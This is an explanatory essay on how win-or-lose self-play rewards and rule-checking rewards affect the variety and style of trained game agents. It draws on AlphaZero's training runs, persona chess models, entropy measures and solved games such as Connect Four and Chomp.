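# Win-or-lose self-play and rule-checking rewards: what each does to the style of trained agents

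## What do the two training signals reward, and what counts as style?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training then makes actions with a high reward more likely. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each situation, and in current systems it is usually a neural network. In chess, the situation is a position, the action is a move, and the policy gives the probability of each move. An agent that needs an opponent can practise in self-play, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines as the agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself.

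A network can also learn by imitation, in which training adjusts it to predict the next move in records of past games. Fine-tuning continues this training on narrower material, such as the games of a single player. Developers often train a network by imitation first and with rewards afterwards, so it may already have habits when reward training begins.

### Two rewards on one chess position

Suppose White opens with two bad pawn moves, f3 and then g4, and Black plays e5 in between. Black now has thirty legal moves, one of which, queen to h4, is checkmate.

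An outcome reward depends only on the final result of the game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) used this kind of reward for AlphaZero, which learned chess from self-play: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw, +1 for a win, and nothing before the end. Queen to h4 ends the game and gets +1 immediately. The other twenty-nine moves get no immediate reward, so their value is the average result of the games that follow, which depends on how well both sides play. If Black makes a quiet developing move and still wins later, that move is also credited with +1, because the reward for a win is the same on move sixty as on move two.

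A rule-validity reward depends only on whether the output obeys stated rules. A program called a verifier checks this immediately, without an opponent or any further play. Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) designed such a reward for chess language models in *Mixture of Masters*. These models write moves as text, one character at a time, so they can produce illegal moves. Any legal move scores 1, so a queen move that gives checkmate earns no more than an idle push of the a-pawn. Text that is not chess notation scores −1. A well-formed but illegal move scores 0.5 minus its distance in spelling from the nearest legal move, so a near miss scores higher than nonsense.

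So the rule-validity reward creates ties between moves by design. Under an outcome reward, whether two moves tie depends on chess itself and on the players who finish the game.

Language models that solve mathematics problems often learn from a reward that resembles both signals. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier scores the model's response, typically by checking its final answer. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the correct responses to a problem as a set whose members all receive 1, while all other responses receive 0. This reward depends on getting the result right, as a reward for winning a game does. But it is the same for every correct solution, however the model reached it, just as a rule check scores all legal moves equally.

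### The claim about strength and legality

Frisoni and colleagues trained ten persona experts by fine-tuning copies of one small chess language model, each on the games of one grandmaster, such as Viswanathan Anand, Magnus Carlsen or Hikaru Nakamura. The experts sometimes produced illegal moves, so the researchers added a phase of training with the legality reward. They also explain why they did not reward strength.

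They considered rewarding the experts for the results of complete games or for how Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any human player, graded each move. They argue that either reward would push all the experts "toward convergence on objectively optimal play" and necessarily erase the patterns that each had learned from its grandmaster. In their account, the legality reward trains an expert only to follow the rules, so the habits it learned by imitation still govern which legal move it plays. The legality reward is also more practical, because checking legality requires only one move, whereas a result requires a whole game, with hundreds of sequential runs of the network.

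In any position, the ranking of moves by strength is the same for every expert, whichever player's games it learned from. Under the win-or-lose reward, an expert modelled on a cautious player and one modelled on an attacker both gain by choosing moves higher in that ranking, so their play becomes more alike. Under the legality reward, an expert that already plays a legal move gains nothing by switching to another, so the reward gives it no incentive to change which legal moves it prefers.

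### Style, strength and error

Chess players disagree about whether style exists. Anatoly Karpov, a former world champion, said that he had none and looked only for the best move. Frisoni and colleagues argue that style does exist, as a pattern of preferences that appears in positions with several viable continuations. A position with only one correct move can't reveal style, so overlooking queen to h4 in the example above is a mistake rather than a matter of style.

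*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on decision-making in video games, likewise starts from the condition that style requires more than one viable option. Lin's example is unrestricted Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game with a known winning method for the first player. Once players know the method, they show no style by following it. Lin also requires an agent's choices to stay consistent with its own preferences from one decision to the next. Together, these conditions give a working definition of style as a set of stable preferences among options that the rules, and often the result, leave open.

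Whether a move is "viable" depends on the opponent. Against a perfect opponent, a move is viable only if it preserves the result that best play would reach, but a slightly unsound sacrifice may be viable against a human, and some players' reputations rest on such moves. A survey by Frisoni and colleagues suggests that players use this looser sense. Of the 50 people surveyed, mostly participants in a university tournament in Bologna, 92% said that playing style exists. Asked what makes a player recognisable, 88% chose a leaning towards attack or defence, while 36% chose decisions between objectively equivalent moves. Seventy per cent agreed that style would lose its meaning if chess were solved. The sample is small, but the answers suggest a complication for any test of the claim, because some of what players call style probably makes their play slightly weaker. An outcome reward directly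 discourages that part of style, whatever it does to choices between equally good moves.

But strength and style are different properties. Lin separates differences in process from differences in outcome. Two agents differ in process if their policies give some action different probabilities in at least one situation. They differ in outcome if their expected results, such as win rates, differ. Neither difference implies the other. Professional Go players with similar Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have individual styles that followers of the game recognise. Conversely, two agents with the same policy can get different results because they began in different situations or had different partners.

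Agents can earn equal scores with different play because a reward can have more than one best policy. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical analysis of rewards for language models, describes this as degeneracy. When two actions have exactly the same value, policies that choose either one are equally optimal, so the reward doesn't determine which of them training produces. Lin points out that random starting weights and random sampling alone can make agents trained with the same reward and the same algorithm behave differently.

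### Variety within one agent and difference between agents

Saying that training "reduces diversity" can mean two things. It can mean less within-agent variety, which is how widely one agent's choices vary in a given situation, or less between-agent difference, which is how much the choices of separately trained agents differ in that situation. The claim about persona experts concerns between-agent difference, or whether the Carlsen model and the Anand model still play differently after training.

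Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, makes the distinction exact. For a policy p it is

H(p) = −Σ p(m) log₂ p(m),

where the sum runs over the moves m. Entropy is 0 bits when one move is certain and 1 bit when two moves are equally likely. Now take N agents and a fixed position s. Pick one agent at random, with equal chances, call its identity K, and let it choose a move M. Write pₖ for the policy of agent k in that position. Then

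H(M|s) = (1/N) Σₖ H(pₖ) + I(K; M|s).

The left side is the uncertainty about the move for an observer who does not know which agent is playing. The first term on the right is the average within-agent variety. The last term, the mutual information between agent and move, is the between-agent difference. It measures how much learning who is playing reduces the observer's uncertainty about the move, which equals how much a single move reveals about who played it.

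To derive the equation, let p̄ be the average of the N policies. The entropy of p̄ equals the average over agents of −Σ pₖ(m) log₂ p̄(m). Each of these sums equals H(pₖ) plus the Kullback-Leibler divergence of pₖ from p̄, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The average of those divergences is I(K; M|s).

Research on groups of agents already uses this quantity. In *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2022) write it as the objective behind several methods that train policies to differ. *Celebrating Diversity in Shared Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes it as the information an agent's identity gives about its action. Ba and colleagues apply it, as Jensen-Shannon diversity, to slightly altered copies of one language model.

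Two agents choosing between the opening moves e4 and d4 are enough to show how the terms behave.

| Agent A | Agent B | Total (bits) | Within agents | Between agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always e4 | Always d4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| e4 half the time, d4 half | e4 half the time, d4 half | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| e4 80%, d4 20% | e4 20%, d4 80% | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Always e4 | Always e4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, each agent always plays one move, and the two agents' moves differ, so a single move identifies the player. In the second row, both agents choose evenly between the two moves, so nobody could tell them apart. Pooling both agents' moves would give the same 1 bit of variety in each of the first three rows.

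The two terms can also move in opposite directions. If training turned the 80–20 preferences in the third row into fixed habits, within-agent variety would fall from 0.72 to 0 and between-agent difference would rise from 0.28 to 1. So showing that a reward makes each agent more predictable does not show that it makes agents more alike.

The measure has to compare all agents on the same positions, because players with different opening repertoires reach different positions in their own games. It also has to compare the agents' behavior rather than their parameters, since networks with different parameters can behave the same way, as *System Neural Diversity* (2023) points out. The way moves are drawn from the policy matters too. In their matches against Stockfish, Frisoni and colleagues had each model play its most probable move, which removes within-agent variety from the games even where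 the underlying policy has plenty. Mutual information also registers any difference between agents, including different kinds of blunders, so it measures style only when combined with a check on move quality.

The same distinction matters in a dispute about language models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models repeat themselves and also resemble each other. Its researchers collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to open-ended requests. The 50 most similar responses to a request came from about eight different models on average, whereas they would all have come from one model if the models were fully distinct. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this work measures similarity by comparing answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. They find that much of the measured similarity comes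 simply from answering the same prompt, though some remains after they allow for this. Similarly, two chess agents will often choose the same move merely because the position offers few sensible ones.

### Different starting points

A model trained by imitation has a style before it receives any reward. Frisoni and colleagues fine-tuned copies of a general chess model into persona experts, each imitating one grandmaster. They then measured how often the general model and each expert predicted the grandmaster's actual move in games kept out of training. The general model was right 43% to 49% of the time, depending on the player. Fine-tuning raised the figure for Anish Giri from 44.6% to 49.3% but made almost no difference for Alireza Firouzja. Most of an expert's play is therefore common to all the experts, and its persona is a modest shift from that shared play. A reward could remove that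 shift while changing only a small fraction of the expert's moves.

Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero from random weights, with no knowledge of chess beyond the rules. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, therefore describes its training as *tabula rasa*, or blank-slate, learning. AlphaZero had no persona beforehand, so any preferences it ended with formed during self-play. The natural question for such an agent is whether separate training runs produce the same preferences. A persona expert already has preferences when training begins, so the question becomes whether they survive.

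AlphaZero's outcome reward acted on an untrained network, while the persona experts' legality reward acted on networks that had already learned human habits. Any difference in their styles could therefore come from the reward, the starting point, or both. The amount of training also differs greatly. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 steps on batches of 4,096 positions, while each persona expert received 6,000 steps of legality training, with eight candidate moves for each of eight positions per step. So little reward training may leave style intact because it changes little about the network overall.

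A cleaner test would train one copy of each persona expert on the outcome reward and another on the legality reward, for equally long. It would measure how varied each agent's moves are, and how much the agents differ from one another, on the same positions before and after training. Frisoni and colleagues rejected the outcome reward without testing it, arguing that it was incompatible with their aims. If the legality reward were instead applied to a network with random weights, the network would have no grandmaster's habits to start from, so any preferences among legal moves would have to come from the starting weights and chance in sampling.

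## Does win-or-lose self-play lead separately trained agents to the same play?

In the most direct test so far, self-play did not lead separately trained agents to the same play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compared four training runs of AlphaZero that started from different random seeds, the numbers that determine a run's chance events, such as its initial weights. Self-play gave each version a strong preference for how Black should answer one of the oldest openings in chess, but the four versions split two against two over which answer they preferred.

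### AlphaZero's training loop

AlphaZero uses a single neural network that takes a position and outputs p, a probability for each move, and v, an estimate between −1 and 1 of the final result for the side to move. At the start of training the weights are random, so p is roughly uniform and v carries no information.

The program does not play directly from p. Before each move of a training game it runs 800 simulations of how play might continue, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. A simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network supplies a value for that position, and the program adds it to a running average for every move along the line. At each step the simulation takes the move m with the highest score on this formula, given by Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*:

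Q(m) + C · P(m) · √N / (1 + n(m)).

Here Q(m) is the average value found after m so far, P(m) is the network's probability for m, n(m) is the number of earlier visits to m, N is the number of visits to the position, and C sets the weight on exploration. The search therefore favours moves with high average values, high network probabilities, or few earlier visits. When the simulations end, each move's share of the visits gives its probability in a new set, π, which is usually better than p because it includes the results of looking ahead.

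AlphaZero chooses its move from π. The other side does the same with the same network, and the game continues to a result z of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which Silver and colleagues define, apart from a small penalty on large weights, as

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p.

The squared term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The other term, −Σ π(m) log p(m), is smallest when p equals π, so it trains the network to predict what the search would choose without running the search. The updated network then plays the next games. In the 2017 chess run, this cycle covered 44 million games.

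The result of a game affects the move probabilities indirectly. It corrects v, v steers the search, and the search's visits become the target for p. Repeating this process can turn a small difference in estimated value into a large difference in move probability. Suppose the network gives two moves a probability of one half each but values one of them 0.01 higher, or half a percentage point of expected score. With C at 1.25 and 800 simulations, the formula gives the higher-valued move about 56% of the visits. If training moves p to match, the next search gives it about 61%, and after ten such rounds its share is about 90%. This example ignores the random noise described below and assumes that the gap in value persists. If the two values were equal, the search would divide its visits roughly in proportion to p, preserving any preference the network already had.

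In either case, the moves could be equally good. The 0.01 gap could be an error in v, and two runs could make opposite errors.

### Where variety enters and where it goes

If AlphaZero always played the move its search had visited most, it would repeat much the same game in training and learn little. Silver and colleagues therefore had it choose training moves at random, with probabilities proportional to their visit counts. In the runs that McGrath and colleagues studied, it did this only for the first thirty plies (a ply is one move by one side), then played the most-visited move. It also mixed random noise into the network's move probabilities so that the search would sometimes examine moves to which the network gave very low probabilities.

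In matches, AlphaZero plays the most-visited move from the start instead of choosing randomly, so a move with 51% of the visits is always played over one with 49%. Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, describe the resulting system as "approximately deterministic" when the amount of search is fixed. They had to reintroduce random sampling for the first twenty plies to get the thousands of different games they needed for a study of chess variants. In another experiment, the program always played its best move from fixed openings, but the games still varied a little because the parallel threads of the search did not run in exactly the same order each time.

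The network behind this nearly deterministic player gives probability to many more moves than its match games suggest. Tomašev and colleagues measured the entropy of the network's move choices, without search, over the first twenty plies of a game. It was 28.58 nats (the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural), compared with 64.96 nats for choosing evenly among all legal moves. Per ply, that is like choosing among about four equally likely moves instead of about twenty-six. The entropy also depends heavily on the opening. Over the twenty plies after 1. e4 it was 23.72 nats, compared with 29.54 after 1. Nf3, because the network strongly prefers one particular defence to 1. e4.

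So the variety within an AlphaZero agent's play depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the program samples among the moves its search has visited. *Search-contempt* (2025), a proposal for cheaper training of such engines, identifies temperature as the main source of variety in AlphaZero's training games and recommends a different value for matches than for training. This variety caused problems early on for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. According to the forum post *Lc0 with latest test30 nets is vastly superior positionally*, the project's volunteers kept the temperature constant for whole games to get diverse openings, but the same randomness damaged the engine's endgames, where one careless move can lose a won position.

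### How openings came and went

Silver and colleagues tracked how often AlphaZero played the twelve most popular human openings during training. It discovered all twelve without seeing a human game and played each frequently, but their shares of its games rose and fell as training went on. The trained program convincingly beat Stockfish in 100-game matches starting from each of the twelve, so even the openings that declined still worked against another opponent. But in self-play the opponent has the same network and finds the same replies, so even a slight disadvantage may be enough to make AlphaZero abandon an opening.

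McGrath and colleagues traced the same process in more detail. The network chose roughly uniformly among opening moves for the first 25,000 of a million training steps. Then 1. e4 became an established choice within about 10,000 steps, or 1% of the training. After 1. e4 e5, the network began playing both 2. d4 and 2. Nf3, then stopped playing 2. d4 almost as quickly as it had started.

*selfplay5 evolution*, one developer's notes on many AlphaZero-style runs of 5×5 Go, suggests why openings come and go. An opening may first succeed by luck, because the opponent has not yet found the right reply. Once it does, the opening begins to lose, though it can recover if a good answer to that reply turns up later. Chance therefore partly determines which openings a run explores early on, even if later training corrects many of the early mistakes.

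Overall, the network's choice of first moves narrowed during training. Before training, it spread its probability evenly over White's twenty possible first moves, an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million steps, the entropy was 2.76, 2.81 and 3.02 bits in three separate runs, about the same as an even choice among seven or eight moves. Some of the remaining spread comes from noise and random sampling in the training games, so the entropy probably overstates how many first moves the network rates as good.

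Human players' first moves became more varied over time, while AlphaZero's became less so. In the surviving games from 1400 to 1800, almost everyone opened with 1. e4, and the entropy of the first move was only 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play. The human figures pool many players' games, whereas each AlphaZero figure describes a single agent, so the levels are not strictly comparable, but the trends clearly differ. McGrath and colleagues point out that narrowing also has a practical benefit for AlphaZero, because when the network discards weak moves, the search can look further ahead along the remaining ones.

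### Four runs and one opening

Each run narrows its play, but separate runs may not narrow to the same moves. McGrath and colleagues examined this in the Ruy Lopez, which begins 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5. White's bishop attacks the knight that defends Black's pawn on e5. Black has two main replies. In the Berlin defence, 3...Nf6, Black develops the other knight and attacks White's pawn on e4. With 3...a6, Black attacks the bishop with a pawn to make it capture the knight or retreat.

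These are the probabilities that the four networks gave to Black's moves, without search, after a million training steps. The last column is the remainder.

| Training run | 3...Nf6 (Berlin) | 3...a6 | 3...Bc5 | All other moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| Run 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Run 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Run 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 5.2% |

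McGrath and colleagues did not find the split surprising because, according to chess theory, neither reply is much better than the other. If both moves lead to about the same result, the reward barely favors either, and chance events early in training can determine which one a run settles on. But all four runs gave 3...Bc5, another move that humans play, about 1% or less.

We can apply the previous section's decomposition of variety to this table by treating all other moves as a single option and picking one of the four runs at random. The total uncertainty about Black's move is then 1.30 bits, of which 0.63 bits is within-agent variety and 0.67 bits is between-agent difference. So about half of the variety in this position comes from differences between runs. If each network always played its most probable move, within-agent variety would fall to zero and between-agent difference would rise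 to 1 bit, so one move would show which pair of runs the player came from. A full search might choose a different move, so these figures describe the networks and not necessarily how AlphaZero would play in a match.

Other AlphaZero networks from the same company also played the Berlin. The version that Tomašev and colleagues trained strongly preferred it, and the 2017 version played it in the two sample games in which it had Black against Stockfish. Anyone who had seen only these versions might have concluded that self-play always leads to the Berlin. Human experts long considered it slightly worse than 3...a6, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who co-wrote both later studies, made it respectable at the top level.

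This evidence is limited to four runs by one team and one position, which the researchers chose as an example of how preferences can differ. If a position had only one good move, the runs would presumably all choose it, and we can't tell from one example how often they would choose different moves across a whole game. Still, one clear case is enough to refute the strongest convergence claim, that an outcome reward leads every agent to the same play.

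AlphaZero's four runs are weaker evidence against what Frisoni and colleagues said about their persona experts, because AlphaZero had no learned habits to lose. The runs show that self-play can produce differences between agents, but not that it would preserve existing ones. An expert trained on Anand's games might lose his preferences among equally good moves and acquire others by chance. It would still be distinguishable from the other experts, but no longer by its resemblance to Anand.

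### Different runs, different blind spots

Puzzle results from ordinary AlphaZero agents also show that separate runs differ. Zahavy and colleagues trained three of these agents from different seeds, for comparison with a version of AlphaZero they had trained to be diverse. They tested the three agents on five sets of chess puzzles, many chosen because they confuse engines. On all five sets, the three agents together solved more puzzles than one agent alone.

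The researchers scored the group in two ways. The more generous score counted a puzzle as solved if any of the three agents found the answer. This exaggerates what the group could achieve in practice, since someone would need to know the answer to pick the right agent. For the stricter score, a rule chose one agent without access to the solution, using search statistics such as the value each agent assigned to its best move. The group beat the single agent on this score too, so the differences between runs were of some practical use. However, training three agents takes three times as much computation as training one.

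Zahavy and colleagues attribute the gain to the size of chess. Trial and error could in principle find perfect play, but the game is far too large for that. Each run ends at one of several near-optimal solutions, and which one depends on its memory, its computing budget and the games it happened to play. In another of their experiments, the choice of training games made a large difference. An ordinary agent solved only 3.64% of a set of positions built around puzzles by the physicist Roger Penrose. When the researchers started half of its training games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, an agent of the same design solved 96.23%. Self-play from the normal starting position had hardly ever taken the ordinary agent to positions of this kind, so it had not learned to judge them. Two runs that favour different openings will also practise on different positions, so their strengths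 and weaknesses may come to differ.

But these results are weak evidence about style, because a puzzle usually has only one correct solution. The gain from combining runs shows that they fail on different puzzles. The agents were also weaker than the best AlphaZero, because the researchers used a faster training setup for this comparison. Stronger agents might overlap more in the puzzles they solve. The Ruy Lopez split is better evidence of a difference in style, since both replies are sound.

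### Leela's records and work since 2025

These AlphaZero studies date from 2017 to 2023. Leela Chess Zero could be a place to repeat the comparison, because the project has trained many networks in public. According to its *Networks and Runs* page, each official run uses reinforcement learning, and every new network generates the games used to train its successor. On the chess site Lichess, a volunteer called Erdmundr has kept separate logs of the opening preferences of runs T50, T51 and T60.

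Leela's runs differ in more than their seeds. Developers changed network designs and training settings between runs, and sometimes during one, so a difference in openings between T51 and T60 could come from a deliberate change as easily as from chance. The 2020 forum thread *Policy determining quiet early opening preferences of Leela* reports that Leela's early opening preferences differed markedly depending on whether the network had trained on ordinary chess or on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The two games are much alike after several moves, so the training games seem to have had a lasting effect on the network's preferences. This supports the idea that a network's history shapes its style, but it does not show what happens when two runs differ only by chance.

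More recent comparisons of training runs with different random seeds come mostly from outside chess, and they find more agreement. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) compares five self-play runs in a card game in which players give each other hints. The runs agreed closely on the common kinds of play and differed widely only on kinds that each made up less than 1% of the total. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports a similar result for five separately trained simulated drivers. Drivers from different runs did about as well together as drivers from the same run, both in completing their routes and in realism, which showed that they had not developed private conventions that worked only with copies of themselves.

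Neither task is a contest that one side wins and the other loses, so neither has AlphaZero's reward. The driving test also measures results rather than choices, and two drivers could brake at different moments or choose different gaps in traffic and still get along well. The card-game test is more informative because it compares the plays themselves. The pattern there differs from the one in the Ruy Lopez, where the runs split over a main line of opening theory. A plausible explanation is that runs diverge where the alternatives are about equally good or where training provides little experience, as is more often the case in rare situations.

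Within chess, *Personality Requires Struggle* (2026) appears at first to contradict the AlphaZero result. It describes agents that combine a chess move predictor with a control layer improved by simulated evolution rather than by AlphaZero's training loop. When the opponent used the same model, the agents became "self-erasing" within 7 to 13 generations, and the paper suggests that AlphaZero-style self-play may suppress variety too. When the opponent was a different engine, ten runs from different seeds ended with distinct preferences. About 81% of the variation in the measured behaviour was between runs rather than within them (intraclass correlation 0.81).

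The suggestion about AlphaZero is an analogy, since the experiment did not use AlphaZero's method. It fits a single AlphaZero run, where the range of openings shrinks during training, but not the differences between runs, because AlphaZero also trained against its own network and its four versions still differed on the Ruy Lopez. The results from the evolved agents raise the possibility that the choice of opponent affects how far separate agents diverge, even when the reward for winning stays the same. The AlphaZero studies did not test this.

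## How many ways of playing does a win-or-lose reward leave open?

A legality reward gives every legal move in a position the same, highest reward. Under an outcome reward, if both sides play perfectly afterwards, the highest reward goes to every move that keeps the best result the player can force. There are never more of these than there are legal moves, but how many fewer varies by position. Where several moves keep that result, separate training runs can settle on different ones, as AlphaZero's four runs did in the Ruy Lopez.

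### Noughts and crosses

Noughts and crosses, or tic-tac-toe, is small enough to check completely. The first player, X, has nine legal opening moves, and all nine lead to a draw if both sides then play perfectly, so the outcome reward leaves X as much freedom on the first move as the legality reward does. It leaves O less freedom in reply, because some of O's legal moves lose against perfect play.

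| X opens in | Legal replies for O | Replies that hold the draw |
|---|---|---|
| A corner | 8 | 1: the centre |
| The centre | 8 | 4: any corner |
| The middle of an edge | 8 | 4: the centre, either corner next to X, or the opposite edge |

An agent that keeps to n moves in a position can have at most log₂ n bits of variety there. For O's reply, the legality reward always allows 3 bits, while the outcome reward allows 2 bits after a centre or edge opening and none after a corner opening. The same limit applies to the pooled moves of a group of agents, so it also restricts how much they can differ from one another. Agents may vary less than the limit allows, since one that always opens in the centre earns as much as one that varies its openings.

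### How mistakes break ties

X's nine openings earn the same average reward only if O makes no mistakes. Suppose O picks its first reply at random with probability ε and otherwise picks a correct one, and both sides play perfectly from then on. After a corner opening, seven of the eight replies lose, so X's average reward is 7ε/8. After a centre or edge opening, four of the eight lose, so the average is ε/2. The corner is therefore the best opening by 3ε/8, even though all nine have the same value under perfect play.

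In self-play the opponent improves along with the agent, so ε and the corner's advantage both shrink during training. But an agent that has learned to open in the corner gains nothing by switching once the openings are equal again. The preference also depends on which mistakes the opponent makes. If O had learned the right reply to a corner opening but not to a centre opening, X would do better to open in the centre. Two agents whose early opponents had different weaknesses could therefore learn different habits and keep them after those weaknesses had disappeared.

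Chess may be similar. Tomašev and colleagues describe a widely held hypothesis that chess is a draw under perfect play, and their AlphaZero results are consistent with it. White scored 54.1% in self-play games at the end of training, 51.8% when the trained program had one second per move, and 50.8% when it had one minute. Even the King's Gambit, an opening that gave Black a substantial advantage in the one-second games, usually ended in a draw in preliminary tests with more time. If chess is a draw, many of White's twenty first moves may be equal under perfect play, and AlphaZero's preferences among them may partly reflect how hard it is to find the right replies.

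### Slack moves

An outcome reward also leaves an agent free to choose how it wins. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (Schmidt, Moran and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "slack moves" for the moves that look plainly inferior and that AlphaZero-type agents often make once they are winning. The reward doesn't depend on the size or speed of a win, so the agent gains nothing from a tidier one.

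Some of the chess variants that Tomašev and colleagues studied show this clearly. In one, players may capture their own pieces, and AlphaZero occasionally captured its own queen, mostly for no purpose in positions it was already winning. In another, stalemate counts as a win, and AlphaZero often stalemated its opponent when it could have given checkmate.

Slack moves can turn a won game into a draw. Schmidt and colleagues trained agents on a small game in which two chess kings start at opposite ends of a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by reaching the far end or capturing the other king. In one position, one move wins in 11 plies, another wins in 15, and every other move loses. The plain reward for winning is the same for both winning moves. For part of training, agents with this reward kept choosing moves that preserved a theoretical win but delayed the end of the game,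 until it reached the move limit and counted as a draw. So a policy can choose a winning move in every position and still fail to win, if its moves never bring the win closer. The agents eventually unlearned this, but even at the end of training they didn't resist as long as possible in lost positions.

Go gives the best evidence about slack moves because it has a numerical score. *SAI* (2019) compared Leela Zero, an open-source Go program trained on wins and losses, with SAI, a related program that can aim for a larger margin. On a small 9×9 board, Leela Zero won all 200 of its test games and SAI won 194 out of 200. Two strong amateurs examined 20 games from each program without knowing which had played them. They judged the winner's play free of inferior moves in 18 of SAI's games but only 11 of Leela Zero's.

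*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains that rewarding the score creates a different problem, because a small chance of a huge win can outweigh a large chance of a narrow one. For example, a safe move might win by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise lose by half a point, while a gamble wins by 40 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. The average margin is 0.4 points for the safe move and 5 points for the gamble, so a score reward favours the gamble even though it usually loses.

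Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022), in *Leela Zero Score*, trained a Go agent on the score instead of on wins. It learned to play sensibly but aggressively, and it seemed unwilling to sacrifice a few stones for a better result. In balanced positions it often tried to enlarge its margin instead of settling for a narrow win, and lost as a result. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, beat it 14–1. Its training had stalled at a level well below SAI's, so some of these habits may simply be weaknesses. Still, the experiment suggests that rewarding margin changes which risks are worth taking, as well as removing slack moves.

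Slack moves could distinguish agents if each agent had its own consistent way of winning. This is plausible for AlphaZero, since its search largely follows the network's prior move probabilities when all moves have the same value. The Go comparison measured how good the moves were, but not whether an agent repeated them.

### Strong play that falls short of perfect play

Training may stop well short of optimal play, even if rewarding strength pushes agents towards it, as Frisoni and colleagues argue. Kong, Ram and Yu tested this in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026), using two games whose best moves a program can calculate exactly.

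In Connect Four, players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four. Victor Allis published a solution in 1988. All seven first moves are legal, but if both sides play perfectly, the first player wins only by starting in the centre column. Starting in either column beside it leads to a draw, and starting in any of the outer four loses.

In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it along with everything below and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left square loses. The first player can force a win on any board with more than one square. If the second player had a winning reply to the removal of only the bottom-right square, the first player could have started with that reply instead, since every move removes the bottom-right square. This proves that a winning first move exists without identifying it, and it can be hard to find. On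 a 9×10 board, only 2 of the 90 first moves win, and on a 10×11 board only 1 of 110 does.

Kong and colleagues trained three AlphaZero-style agents for each game and board, then compared their moves in 60 self-play games with the calculated best moves.

| Game | Best move chosen in full games | Best move chosen in random positions | Games without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 58.9% | 0 of 60 |
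| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 50.0% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 40.0% | 0 of 60 |

The Chomp figures cover only positions with a winning move, so each error gave away a won game. On both boards, the agents made a mistake on the first move of every game. The Connect Four figure overstates the problem because the solver ranks faster wins and slower losses higher, so some moves count as errors even though they don't change the result. In one published game, the ninth move counts as an error because it lost sooner than necessary, though the position was already lost. A win-or-lose reward never discourages such moves.

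The agents did well on square Chomp boards, which have a simple winning method. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, leaving two arms of equal length, and then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. In the sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the agents made the winning move every time there was one.

One reason for the failures may be that a player can make a mistake and still be rewarded for winning. In 814 Connect Four positions, the player to move would have lost against perfect play, but that player won from 117 of them because the opponent also made a mistake. When such games occur in training, they give the value network a misleading target. Kong and colleagues also trained agents with an extra signal that favoured the solver's best moves. These agents played all 60 games perfectly on the 10×11 Chomp board and 34 of 60 on the 9×10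 board, but still none in Connect Four, where their rate of best moves rose to 84.9%. So, at least on the larger Chomp board, the network could learn moves that it had not learned from self-play alone.

Each Chomp agent trained on only 7,000 self-play games and each Connect Four agent on 14,000, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million in chess. Longer training might well close much of the gap. But until agents play perfectly, they can differ in their mistakes as well as in their choices between equally good moves, and a simple comparison of their moves would count both as differences.

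### AlphaZero's effective number of opening moves

Nobody can list all the moves that preserve the result in an ordinary chess opening, but the spread of AlphaZero's move probabilities gives a rough idea of how many it treats as playable. Tomašev and colleagues measured the entropy H, in nats, over 20 plies, which gives an effective number of moves per ply of exp(H/20). The table compares classical chess with a variant that forbids castling, a king-and-rook move that brings the king to safety.

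| Starting point | Classical: entropy | Classical: moves per ply | No castling: entropy | No castling: moves per ply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial position | 28.58 | 4.2 | 27.65 | 4.0 |
| After 1. e4 | 23.72 | 3.3 | 27.42 | 3.9 |
| After 1. Nf3 | 29.54 | 4.4 | 28.40 | 4.1 |

AlphaZero's openings vary less than random legal play, and the gap grows quickly as the opening gets longer. Over 20 plies of classical chess, AlphaZero's play is as varied as picking evenly among about 2.6 trillion sequences, compared with 1.6 × 10²⁸ for random play. Training on game outcomes has therefore removed nearly all legal openings, but it leaves far more than any player could learn.

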